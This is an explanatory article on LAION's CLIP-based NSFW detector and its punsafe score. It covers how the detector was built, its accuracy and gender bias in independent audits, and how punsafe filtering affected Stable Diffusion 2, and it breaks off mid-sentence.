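# LAION's CLIP-based NSFW detector, the punsafe score, and filtering of training data

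## What is the punsafe score, and how was the detector behind it built?

Punsafe is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an image is to be pornographic or sexualised. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for machine learning, built the detector, a small neural network that produces the score. In March 2022 LAION attached the scores to LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions. Later that year the company Stability AI used them to choose training images for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2. LAION uses the label NSFW ("not safe for work") to mean sexual content, and it ran a separate classifier, Q16, for violence, hate and other disturbing material.

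### CLIP, embeddings and LAION-5B

The detector takes as input the output of a model called CLIP, not an image's pixels. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, and *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) explains that it represents images and texts in a form that lets a computer measure how similar they are. CLIP has one half for images and one for text, and each half turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in the version called ViT-L/14). OpenAI trained the two halves together on 400 million captioned images, pulling each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushing it away from those of other images' captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After this training, images with similar content have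 similar embeddings, and the embedding of a beach photograph is closer to that of the word "beach" than to that of the word "kitchen", although nobody sorted the photographs into categories.

LAION also used CLIP to build the dataset. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the images that had alt-text, the short description a page supplies in case an image cannot load. They dropped texts under five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. They then compared each image with its text using a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, or a multilingual counterpart, and discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. Of about 50 billion candidates, just under 6 billion remained: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion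 with captions whose language the software could not identify. LAION distributes the links and captions, and users download the images themselves.

Text-to-image models are trained on pairs like these. In a model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the caption into embeddings. Training adds random noise to the image, and the model learns to predict that noise with the caption as a guide. Over hundreds of millions of pairs, it learns to associate words with visual patterns, so it can later generate a picture from pure noise and a new prompt. If many of the training images show nudity, the model can learn to generate nudity too.

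### Tagging in place of removal

Any large crawl of the web brings in pornography. LAION used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content as far as it could, and kept and labelled other sexual images. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on how to curate datasets, so they let users decide what suited their task and asked model developers to state which subsets and tags they had used. They expected the filtering to miss some harmful images and remove some harmless ones, and advised against treating the remaining images as truly safe or "production-ready". The illegal-content filter also missed some material, and LAION later released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, after removing links to suspected child sexual abuse material that two partner organisations knew of up to July 2024.

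LAION tagged images for NSFW content before punsafe existed. LAION-400M, the predecessor dataset from August 2021, had a tag with three values, "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW". Schuhmann (2021) describes the rule in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*. CLIP compared each image with a list of category words, some innocuous ("selfie", "landscape") and some sexual, and the tag was assigned from the two closest words rather than by a trained classifier. If both words were sexual, the tag was "NSFW"; if only one was, "UNSURE"; if neither was, "UNLIKELY".

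The tag worked poorly. LAION checked 3,456 samples by hand, and by Schuhmann's count the tag had caught 4 NSFW images, missed 8 and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. Twelve NSFW images are too few to give a precise detection rate, but false alarms far outnumbered correct hits. Schuhmann considered this a minor problem because NSFW images made up less than 1% of the total. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe disagreed. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, they called the tag unreliable as a filter and pointed to older datasets whose makers had screened both the images and the text.

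### Building the detector

For LAION-5B the group wanted a proper classifier that it could publish, which ruled out commercial services. The appendix to *LAION-5B* describes two attempts. The first used EfficientNetV2, an image-recognition network that works directly on pixels. LAION took a version that others had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further to sort images into five classes. It then moved to a much smaller network that takes a ViT-L/14 embedding as input and produces the punsafe score. The appendix does not explain the change, though a likely reason is that the smaller network needs less computation.

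To get labelled examples for both, LAION searched LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for each of the five classes. It added harmless pictures to the "drawing" class from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, and Danbooru, a large archive of anime-style art. It also added NSFW pictures from Danbooru to "hentai", the class for sexual anime and manga. The resulting dataset contained 682,550 images.

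| Class | Images | Label for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | safe |
| Drawing | 39,026 | safe |
| Porn | 207,969 | unsafe |
| Sexy | 37,914 | unsafe |
| Hentai | 28,134 | unsafe |

Most of these labels came from CLIP's own similarity scores. *LAION-5B* mentions manual inspection only for the test images, so where CLIP mislabeled a training image, the detector probably learned the mistake. A keyword search also tends to return clear-cut examples first, so borderline pictures, such as medical images, classical nudes or swimwear advertisements, may be scarcer in the training data than on the web.

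Merging the five classes into two gave "sexy" and hardcore pictures the same label, so the detector was not trained to rank one above the other. A punsafe of 0.6 means that the network rates "unsafe" as somewhat more likely than "safe", not that the image is mildly explicit. A suggestive but clothed photograph can in principle score as high as pornography.

LAION chose the network's design with AutoKeras, a software library that tries several designs and keeps the one that does best on examples held back from training. LAION allowed up to five candidates and held back a tenth of the images. *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the documentation of NVIDIA's re-implementation, lists the layers. A normalisation step first rescales each of the 768 numbers by a stored mean and variance. Four layers then turn the 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256 and finally 1. Between layers, the network applies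 ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Finally, a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the last number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the punsafe score.

The size follows from the layers. Each has one weight for every pair of input and output, plus one constant per output:

- 768 × 64 + 64 = 49,216
- 64 × 512 + 512 = 33,280
- 512 × 256 + 256 = 131,328
- 256 × 1 + 1 = 257

That makes 214,081 parameters. The ViT-L/14 CLIP model, counting both its halves, has 428 million, about two thousand times as many.

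This gap explains why scoring the whole dataset added so little computation. Most of the work was in computing the ViT-L/14 embeddings, which *LAION-5B* reports took a week on 32 NVIDIA A100 processors, each handling 312 images a second. LAION had other uses for those embeddings, about 9 terabytes in all, including a search index over the whole dataset. Once they were computed, the detector only had to read them and do a few hundred thousand multiplications per image, whereas EfficientNetV2 would have had to process billions of images.

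LAION published the detector and its training code. Each CLIP model needs its own version, because a detector trained on one model's embeddings does not work on another's. *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, abhishek-kumar's copy of LAION's repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has files for three models: ViT-L/14 (1.09 megabytes), the smaller ViT-B/32 (232 kilobytes) and ViT-H/14 (22.2 megabytes), a larger model that LAION trained in 2022. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, retrained a slightly simplified version of the detector on the same 682,000 images. NVIDIA includes the original in its data-preparation software. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* page, the detector works only on ready-made ViT-L/14 embeddings, not raw images.

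### What a score means

*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the post that announced the dataset, defines punsafe as the probability that an image is unsafe and counts an image as unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5. At that cut-off, the detector flagged 2.9% of the English subset, 3.3% of the multilingual subset and 3% of the rest, a total of about 175 million images. Beaumont called the cut-off conservative, meaning the true share might be lower, and noted that users could choose another. LAION also reported that the detector was about 96% accurate on a hand-labelled test set.

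A filter drops every image that scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. A threshold of 0.1 removes even images that only faintly resemble the unsafe classes, while 0.98 keeps almost everything. Stability AI used both values in the Stable Diffusion 2 series. In *DataComp*, a retrained version of the detector flagged 7.2% of 40,000 random Common Crawl images at a threshold of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1, twice as many as at 0.3.

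The score also reflects only the image, not its caption. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech classifier over captions from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B and found hateful and aggressive text that remained even after conservative filtering by the NSFW values. Text-to-image models learn from captions too, although missing such text is not a defect in a detector of sexual images.

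The punsafe score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 really are NSFW. A classifier that is calibrated on one mix of images may not be calibrated on another. Of the 682,550 images in the training data, 274,017 (40%) were unsafe, whereas the detector flagged only about 3% of LAION-5B. A network trained on such a high share of unsafe images will give scores that are too high on a collection where unsafe images are much rarer.

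Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is simplest in odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence). For a score s:

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × (0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.40/0.60)

The last two factors multiply to about 0.046, so the correction shrinks the odds roughly 22-fold. A score of 0.5 means even odds, which the correction reduces to 0.046 to 1, a probability of about 4%. A score of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.5%, and 0.98 becomes 69%. An image would need a score of about 0.96 to have an even chance of being NSFW.

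These figures are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that the classifier is calibrated, which a network trained to separate two classes may not be. They also assume that the 3% flagged is the true share of NSFW images, and that safe and unsafe images on the web look like those in the training set, which a keyword search does not guarantee. The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size. As long as NSFW images are far rarer in the dataset than in the training data, a middling punsafe score overstates the chance that an image is NSFW, and a strict threshold will discard many harmless images along with the NSFW ones.

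LAION built its tags into the dataset's search page, where visitors could switch a safe mode on and off. The appendix to *LAION-5B* reports that the tags removed almost all the unsafe results. This made LAION confident that training a generative model on the data would not lead to "unexpectedly unsafe images". However, the evidence comes from search results, and the appendix cites no test on the output of a model trained on the filtered images.

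## How accurate is the detector, and what does it get wrong?

LAION published test results for both of the classifiers it trained, but the results are more detailed for the EfficientNetV2 model, which it later replaced. It tested this model on 1,000 images from each of the five classes, three of which count as NSFW, and checked the labels by hand. The appendix to *LAION-5B* reports that the model flagged 96.45% of the NSFW images (its recall) and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore missed about 106 of the 3,000 NSFW images and wrongly flagged about 160 of the 2,000 safe ones.

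LAION reported only accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, for the small CLIP-based network that produces the punsafe score. Birhane and colleagues cite it as 0.961 on 3,000 hand-labelled images, or about 117 errors. This figure is close to the older model's recall, but accuracy is a different measure, and its meaning depends on the mix of images. If half the images were NSFW, 117 errors would mean a recall of at least 92%. However, the appendix mentions test images that LAION chose to represent the whole dataset. If the 3,000 images were of that kind, only about 90 would be NSFW, and a program that labelled every image safe would be 97% accurate, slightly better than the detector. The detector could then have made 117 errors whether it caught all 90 NSFW images or none of them.

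### From a test set to the web

The older model's rates do not carry over to a web crawl, as a short calculation shows. The share of a collection that a classifier flags depends on its recall R, its false-positive rate F and the true share of NSFW images p:

flagged share = R × p + F × (1 − p)

A classifier with a false positive rate (F) of 7.96% would flag nearly 8% of a collection that contained no NSFW images. For LAION-5B that would be about 466 million images, but the detector flagged about 175 million, or 3%. Even if all those flags were wrong, F would be only about 3%. The rates differ partly because a different network from the one tested flagged LAION-5B, and probably also because of the choice of test images. Half of the safe test images were drawings, which a classifier can easily confuse with sexual anime, while a web crawl contains many product photographs and landscapes that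 don't resemble anything in the unsafe classes.

If 3% of the 5.85 billion images were NSFW and the detector's recall were 96.45%, the filter would miss about 6 million NSFW images. At 80% recall, it would miss 35 million.

But 3% is the share the detector flagged, and the true share may differ. The formula gives the true share for any assumed false-positive rate. The figures in the table below are illustrative because they combine a fixed flagged share of 3% with the older model's recall of 96.45%.

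| Assumed false-positive rate | True share of NSFW images | Share of flags that are correct | NSFW images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 100% | 6.5 million |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 84% | 5.4 million |
| 1% | 2.1% | 67% | 4.4 million |
| 2% | 1.1% | 34% | 2.2 million |

Safe images outnumber NSFW ones so heavily that, with a false-positive rate of 2%, two in three flagged images would be safe. The same rate would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of each.

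There is some direct evidence that the detector misses explicit images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs behind the DataComp benchmark. DataComp's makers had already screened the pool for NSFW content with their retrained version of the detector. Hong and colleagues still found large numbers of images from websites that serve sexually explicit material, and concluded that the filter had failed to remove such content. The detector's recall can't be calculated from this finding, because a picture from a pornographic site can be a harmless logo or portrait.

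### Independent tests on sexual images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers, including "NSFW_Detector", which its reference list identifies as LAION's. The researchers used keywords to collect real images from LAION-5B and AI-generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of them labelled each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. About 10,000 images remained after they discarded unclear ones. The "Sexual" category has 510 real images, 352 of them unsafe, and 544 AI-generated images, 331 of them unsafe.

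The benchmark reports F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The detector scored 0.783 on the real images and 0.678 on the AI-generated ones. For comparison, the third row below shows the score of a program that flags every image, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe images.

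| Classifier | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (OpenAI's general vision model of 2023) | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| Flagging every image (calculated) | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded (trained on AI-generated images) | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet (an open nudity classifier) | 0.650 | 0.596 |

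The detector had a lower F1 score than flagging every image would have achieved, although a filter that dropped everything would be useless for building a dataset. The low score is partly because F1 does not count safe images that are correctly passed, which favours heavy flagging when most of the images are unsafe.

The scores do, however, limit what the detector's recall could have been. With 352 unsafe and 158 safe images, an F1 of 0.783 means recall was between 64% and 93%. It would be 64% if the detector flagged none of the safe images, about 72% if it wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and 93% if it flagged them all. For the AI-generated images, the same calculation gives a range of 51% to 84%. Both ranges are below the 96.45% that LAION reported for its older model.

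These images were harder to classify than a random sample from the web, because the safe ones had turned up in searches for unsafe content and the unsafe ones included suggestive poses as well as pornography. The labels were also uncertain. Across all eleven categories, the annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers rarely passed realistic photographs of nudity as safe, so the detector's recall on plain pornography is probably higher than you would expect from the overall score.

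Many of the misses among AI-generated images were nudes in an artistic style or grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers made painted and tiled versions of real images the classifiers had identified correctly. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell across the three classifiers tested, including LAION's, as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. The detector was trained on images LAION collected in 2021, before AI-generated pictures were common online, so its recall may be lower on a newer crawl.

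### Which harmless images does it flag?

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured the detector's false positives separately for different groups of people. They ran it and two other classifiers on photographs from two standard research collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO, where human annotators had recorded the apparent gender, skin tone and, for GCC, age of the people shown. They treated every photograph as safe, so every flag counted as an error. They set the detector's threshold at 0.7, more lenient than LAION's suggested 0.5.

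The detector made one mistake on 11,685 control images without people. It flagged 2.1% of the MSCOCO photographs and 7.5% of the GCC photographs, and most of the errors involved women.

| Photographs of | GCC | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5% | 5.1% |
| Men | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| People with lighter skin | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| People with darker skin | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Some of the flagged GCC pictures may be suggestive, which LAION's definition counts as unsafe. But GCC's makers had already removed images that set off pornography detectors, and Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. They also covered random parts of each image and recorded how the score changed. In almost every picture, the face affected the score most, especially if it was a woman's. In one photograph, the score depended on a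 woman's face even though the man beside her was showing far more skin.

The most likely source of this bias is the detector's training data. The audit also tested Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses ViT-L/14 embeddings too but compares them with a fixed list of concepts and isn't trained on labelled images. Its gap between women and men on GCC was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for the detector. If women appear far more often in the pornographic training images than in the neutral ones, a network can lower its training error by associating women's faces with pornography. The two classifiers also use different cut-offs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

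In the audit's table, the false-positive rate also varied by age. It was 12.3% for people aged 15 to 29, 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64, 1.2% for children under 15 and zero for people over 64. But according to the audit's text, the detector flagged children most often, which contradicts the table.

A filter with these error rates changes the ratio of men to women in a dataset. The GCC sample has 1.75 photographs of men for each photograph of a woman, and dropping everything scoring above 0.7 would raise the ratio to about 2.1. The audit did not measure recall because there was no reliable set of NSFW images available to it and downloading one raised ethical concerns.

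Nude art is another common source of false positives, although the main study of it did not include LAION's detector. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three other classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. NudeNet flagged 34.7% of the artworks, OpenNSFW2 flagged 47.9%, and Private Detector flagged 21.5%. Private Detector also caught only 72% of a set of pornographic images, compared with about 95% for the other two, so it was more permissive in general and no better at telling art from pornography.

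LAION's detector may treat paintings more leniently, since LAION used pictures from WikiArt as examples of safe drawings. That would fit Qu and colleagues' finding that the detector missed some artistic nudes. They counted it as an error when the detector passed a painted nude, while Riccio and colleagues would count that as a success. Measured accuracy on such images therefore depends on what the tester considers NSFW.

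### What the score does not measure

Punsafe ignores captions, so filtering by it leaves some hateful text in place. Birhane and colleagues tested 12.8 million English LAION-5B captions and found only a weak correlation between punsafe and the scores for hateful text (0.23) and aggressive text (0.08). Among images with a punsafe of 0.5 or more, 6.25% of captions were probably hateful. The share was 0.24% below 0.5, but far more images fall in that range, so it still amounts to roughly 5 million captions in the full English set. Some described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommended filtering text and images together, and publishing the raw scores with a description of what each threshold removes.

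The CLIP similarity filter that LAION used to build the dataset is also biased, and it removed about 90% of the candidates, far more than any punsafe threshold would. Hong and colleagues studied the same kind of filter on CommonPool, where the usual setting keeps the best-matching 30%. The filter dropped data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than data relating to other groups, and it favoured Western countries over non-Western ones. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered data, and filtering made them scarcer. If a developer then applies punsafe, the detector's bias against images of women adds to these losses.

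The punsafe score also does not distinguish legal from illegal images. The detector's five training classes describe how sexual an image is, and none concerns age or consent. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Hong and colleagues say there were thousands of such images and that the finding led to the dataset's withdrawal that month. A strict threshold would remove some of this material along with legal pornography, but an image with a low score may still be illegal.

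LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contain only links to the public web, not images, and that it had developed and published its own rigorous filters. The first point is accurate, but anyone who trains a model on the dataset has to download the linked images. LAION removed 2,236 links to produce Re-LAION-5B in 2024, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

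LAION had been more conciliatory toward earlier critics. *LAION-5B* credits the audits of LAION-400M with prompting its improved tags, and strongly advises against using the dataset in any finished product. Stability AI, which had helped pay for LAION-5B, still trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

### The detector in current use

NVIDIA still ships the detector with its data-preparation toolkit. *NSFW Classifier*, a page in the toolkit's 2026 documentation, describes it as light enough to run alongside embedding computation. Cost helps explain why such a small classifier is still in use. GPT-4V did better in UnsafeBench, but Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with it. At that price, scoring LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million.

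Another option is to combine several detectors that need little compute. MONET, a dataset released in May 2026, drops an image if any of several detectors flags it. This rule catches everything its best detector catches, and often more, but it also drops every image that any of them flags by mistake. In the art study, the most aggressive of the three classifiers flagged 47.9% of the censored artworks, but only 55 of the 143 works passed all three, so this rule would have dropped 62%.

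## What did filtering by punsafe change in Stable Diffusion 2?

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after training it on LAION data that still included sexual images. For version 2.0, released in November, the company removed images with a punsafe score above 0.1. After users complained, it raised the threshold to 0.98 for version 2.1, released in December. Researchers have since compared what these versions generate, though the filter was not the only difference between them.

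### The training schedule

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company began training version 2.0 from scratch on LAION-5B images with a punsafe score of at most 0.1 and an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. The aesthetic score comes from another small model, which predicts how attractive people would find an image. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the training schedule for version 2.1, and Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page confirms it for the larger model. In the table, a step is one update of the model's parameters, and the pixel figures give the size of the training images.

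| Model | Starting point | Steps at threshold 0.1 | Steps at threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 base (512 pixels) | From scratch | 550,000 at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | None |
| 2.0 (768 pixels) | 2.0 base | 290,000 | None |
| 2.1 base (512 pixels) | 2.0 base | None | 220,000 |
| 2.1 (768 pixels) | 2.0 (768 pixels) | 55,000 | 155,000 |

The looser filter applied only to the last 14% of all the training steps behind the 2.1 base model and the last 8% of those behind the 768-pixel model. Version 2.1 was therefore trained mostly on strictly filtered data, and its results don't show what training at 0.98 from the start would have done. The model cards are easy to misread because the paragraph on training data in both copies of the 2.1 card still mentions only the 0.1 threshold.

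Neither the cards nor the release post for 2.1 gives the number of images that each threshold removed. At 0.5, LAION's detector flagged 2.9% of the 2.32 billion English pairs, or about 67 million. A threshold of 0.1 removes all of those and more, while 0.98 removes only some of them. The retrained detector in *DataComp* flagged 14.4% of random web images at 0.1. The same rate would remove about 330 million of the English pairs, but this is a guess because both the detector and the images were different. The aesthetic filter also removed images, so the number lost to punsafe alone would be smaller.

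### The dispute over the release

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the filter was meant to protect children. A model that has learned to draw both children and pornography might combine them, and the company cannot supervise an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his message to users on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." He chose to remove the pornography.

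Some users called this censorship. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators argued that new tools should be as free as an artist's brush, which can draw anything. Mostaque replied that none of the critics could explain why a model should be published with both kinds of image in it. He added that people who wanted NSFW content could restore it by fine-tuning, which is much easier than removing something a model has already learned. The filter could therefore limit the model Stability AI released, but not the versions users later made from it.

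Users also complained that prompts asking for the style of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist whose name they had often added to prompts, no longer gave the expected result. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed his work. Mostaque denied this and said the cause was a new text encoder. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) reported the same explanation for the weaker pictures of celebrities, but thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

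### Fewer people in the data

Within weeks, Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" (*Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*, 2022). The company said that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, though pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. It blamed false positives and said that the looser filter in v2.1 still removed adult content.

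The audit by Leu and colleagues makes this believable, because the detector wrongly flagged many photographs of women and far fewer of men, even at a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.1 would flag all of these and probably many more. Stability AI did not say whether the filter removed more images of women than of men, but these error rates suggest that it did.

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 probably brought back mostly harmless pictures. After the rough correction for the rarity of NSFW images, an image with nearly any score in that range is still more likely to be harmless than NSFW. But the change also brought back any explicit images that the detector had scored in that range. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in 2.1, which could be due to the extra pictures of people, the extra training or both.

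OpenAI had run into a similar problem with its image generator DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022, and described it in a post on the model's pre-training mitigations. After OpenAI used its own classifiers to filter sexual and violent images out of the training data, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions, while "man" appeared only 6% less often. The filtered model also produced almost only men when asked for a CEO, a stronger bias than before filtering. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

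OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. Images of a kind that the filter had thinned out look more typical of the unfiltered data, so they received a higher weight:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x)

A punsafe filter with the error rates that Leu and colleagues measured on the GCC photographs would keep 81.5% of the harmless photographs of women and 99.3% of those of men. Reweighting would then count each remaining photograph of a woman about 1.22 times as much as one of a man. OpenAI reported that reweighting reduced the bias that its filter had introduced. But if a filter removes every picture of some kind, such as swimwear photographs, none remain to be given more weight. Stability AI's model cards mention no reweighting,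 and the company changed the threshold instead.

### How much less nudity did version 2 generate?

Most of the measurements use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from the Lexica gallery. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected them for *Safe Latent Diffusion* by searching the gallery for 26 terms in seven categories, such as violence and sexual content, and taking the prompts behind the images that came up. Few of the prompts are explicit, and an automatic toxicity checker flagged only 1.5% of them.

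The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Q16 detects disturbing content in general, but they set NudeNet to detect only exposed genitals.

| I2P category | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.44 |
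| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Overall | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The share fell clearly only for sexual prompts, and by only about a sixth. There was no reason to expect it to fall for other prompts, because the detector does not screen for violence or hate.

Schramowski and colleagues found a much larger effect in a second test, which asked for bodies of 50 nationalities without mentioning nudity. The share of nudes fell from 0.36 in version 1.4 to 0.12 in 2.0. Version 1.4's results varied widely by nationality, with over 75% nudes for Japan, and the training data had the same skew. About 90% of the 100 LAION images closest to the Japanese prompt were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. One plausible reading is that filtering mainly weakens the link between nudity and words that don't call for it, and does less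 when the prompt itself is sexual.

Other researchers counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, generated one image per I2P prompt and found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from 2.0. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, tested version 2.1 and counted 154 exposed female breasts, down from 295 in 1.4. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, used only the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity, and their total fell from 376 in version 1.4 to 197 in 2.1. (The entries in their row for 1.4 actually add up to 385, which hardly changes the result.)

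All three falls are about 48%, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies counted different things. NudeNet also detects armpits, bellies and feet. If these are included, Heng and Soh's total fell by 31%, from 809 to 555. Detections of exposed armpits, which few people would call NSFW, fell by 11%. In Chen and colleagues' results, detections of female breasts fell by 75%, from 116 to 29, while those of exposed feet rose from 31 to 46. Totals that combine such different categories understate the effect on the images that the filter was meant to prevent.

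Version 2.1 could still produce nudity on request. Heng and Soh also generated 1,000 images with a prompt that asked directly for a naked person (one image can contain several detections). Detections of female breasts fell from 1,389 to 685 and of female genitals from 453 to 201, but detections of male chests rose from 8 to 110.

### What the counts can bear

Studies report very different totals for the same model. For version 1.4 on the full set of I2P prompts, Heng and Soh report a total of 809, while *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 209, using a stricter NudeNet setting and counting six kinds of body part instead of nine. Even with the same NudeNet setting as Heng and Soh, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) found 183 exposed female breasts, compared with their 295. Counts for different models therefore can't be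 compared when they come from different studies.

The classifiers also make mistakes. Heng and Soh checked 16 images from their modified model that NudeNet had flagged for female genitals and found that only 10 showed them. NudeNet also often labelled male chests as female. Gandikota and colleagues found too many false alarms for male genitals, so they checked those images by hand and concluded that version 2.0 had reduced images of male genitals by 60%. Partly because of such errors, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) relies mainly on a multimodal language model to judge nudity and reports NudeNet results only for comparison.

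False alarms can make a filter look less effective than it is. If 50 of the detections for each version in Heng and Soh's study were wrong, the real fall would be from 245 to 104, or 58% rather than 48%. Q16's false alarms make little difference here. Schramowski and colleagues estimate them at about 5 or 6 percentage points for sexual prompts, and subtracting these from both versions' rates leaves the relative fall at about a sixth.

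A harder problem is that version 2 also has a different text encoder. Version 1 used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 uses a larger one, OpenCLIP ViT-H, that LAION trained. I2P prompts come from pictures people made with version 1, so they worked with the old encoder. A model that encodes them differently might produce less nudity even without a filter. The new encoder could also have the opposite effect. Schramowski and colleagues note that nobody had filtered its training data for nudity, so it could still represent sexual words in a prompt.

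The other I2P categories provide a rough check because they have the same selection problem and went through the same change of encoder. Their average share rose by about 0.02, while the sexual category's share fell by 0.06. The encoder is therefore less likely to explain the whole fall, although it could have affected sexual prompts more than others.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share an encoder, so comparing them would be a better test of the threshold. Gandikota and colleagues found 417 for version 2.0, and Heng and Soh found 555 for version 2.1. Both groups looked at nine kinds of exposed body part, and their totals for version 1.4 were nearly the same (796 and 809). The higher figure for 2.1 is only weak evidence that the looser filter let some nudity back in, because the 417 counts images and the 555 counts body parts.

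Mostaque attributed the lost artist styles to the encoder's training data, since OpenAI's had contained many artists and celebrities and LAION's did not. But Stability AI said that version 2.1, which used the same encoder as 2.0, was much better at art styles and brought back many of the old prompts, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation. Either the strict filter had removed useful pictures along with the nudes, or 2.0 needed more training.

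To settle these questions, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter. Gandikota and colleagues say that training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that needing so much computation makes it hard to link a particular change in the data to a change in the model.

### Comparison with methods applied after training

Filtering was less effective on these benchmarks than several methods that modify a finished model and need less computation. Schramowski and colleagues proposed safety guidance, which works during image generation. Normally, the model predicts the noise in the image with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference so that the picture follows the prompt. Safety guidance adds a third prediction, based on a list of unwanted concepts, and steers the image away from them. At its strongest setting, it reduced the share of inappropriate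 images on sexual prompts from 0.35 to 0.06 in the unfiltered version 1.4. The share for version 2.0 was 0.29 without guidance and 0.05 with it.

Schramowski and colleagues used this result to argue against removing all such images from training data, because a model can only steer away from something it has learned to recognise. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the guidance off.

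Gandikota and colleagues changed the model's parameters instead. They fine-tuned version 1.4 so that, given the concept c, its noise prediction ε for a noisy image x at step t matched this target, computed with a frozen copy of the original model:

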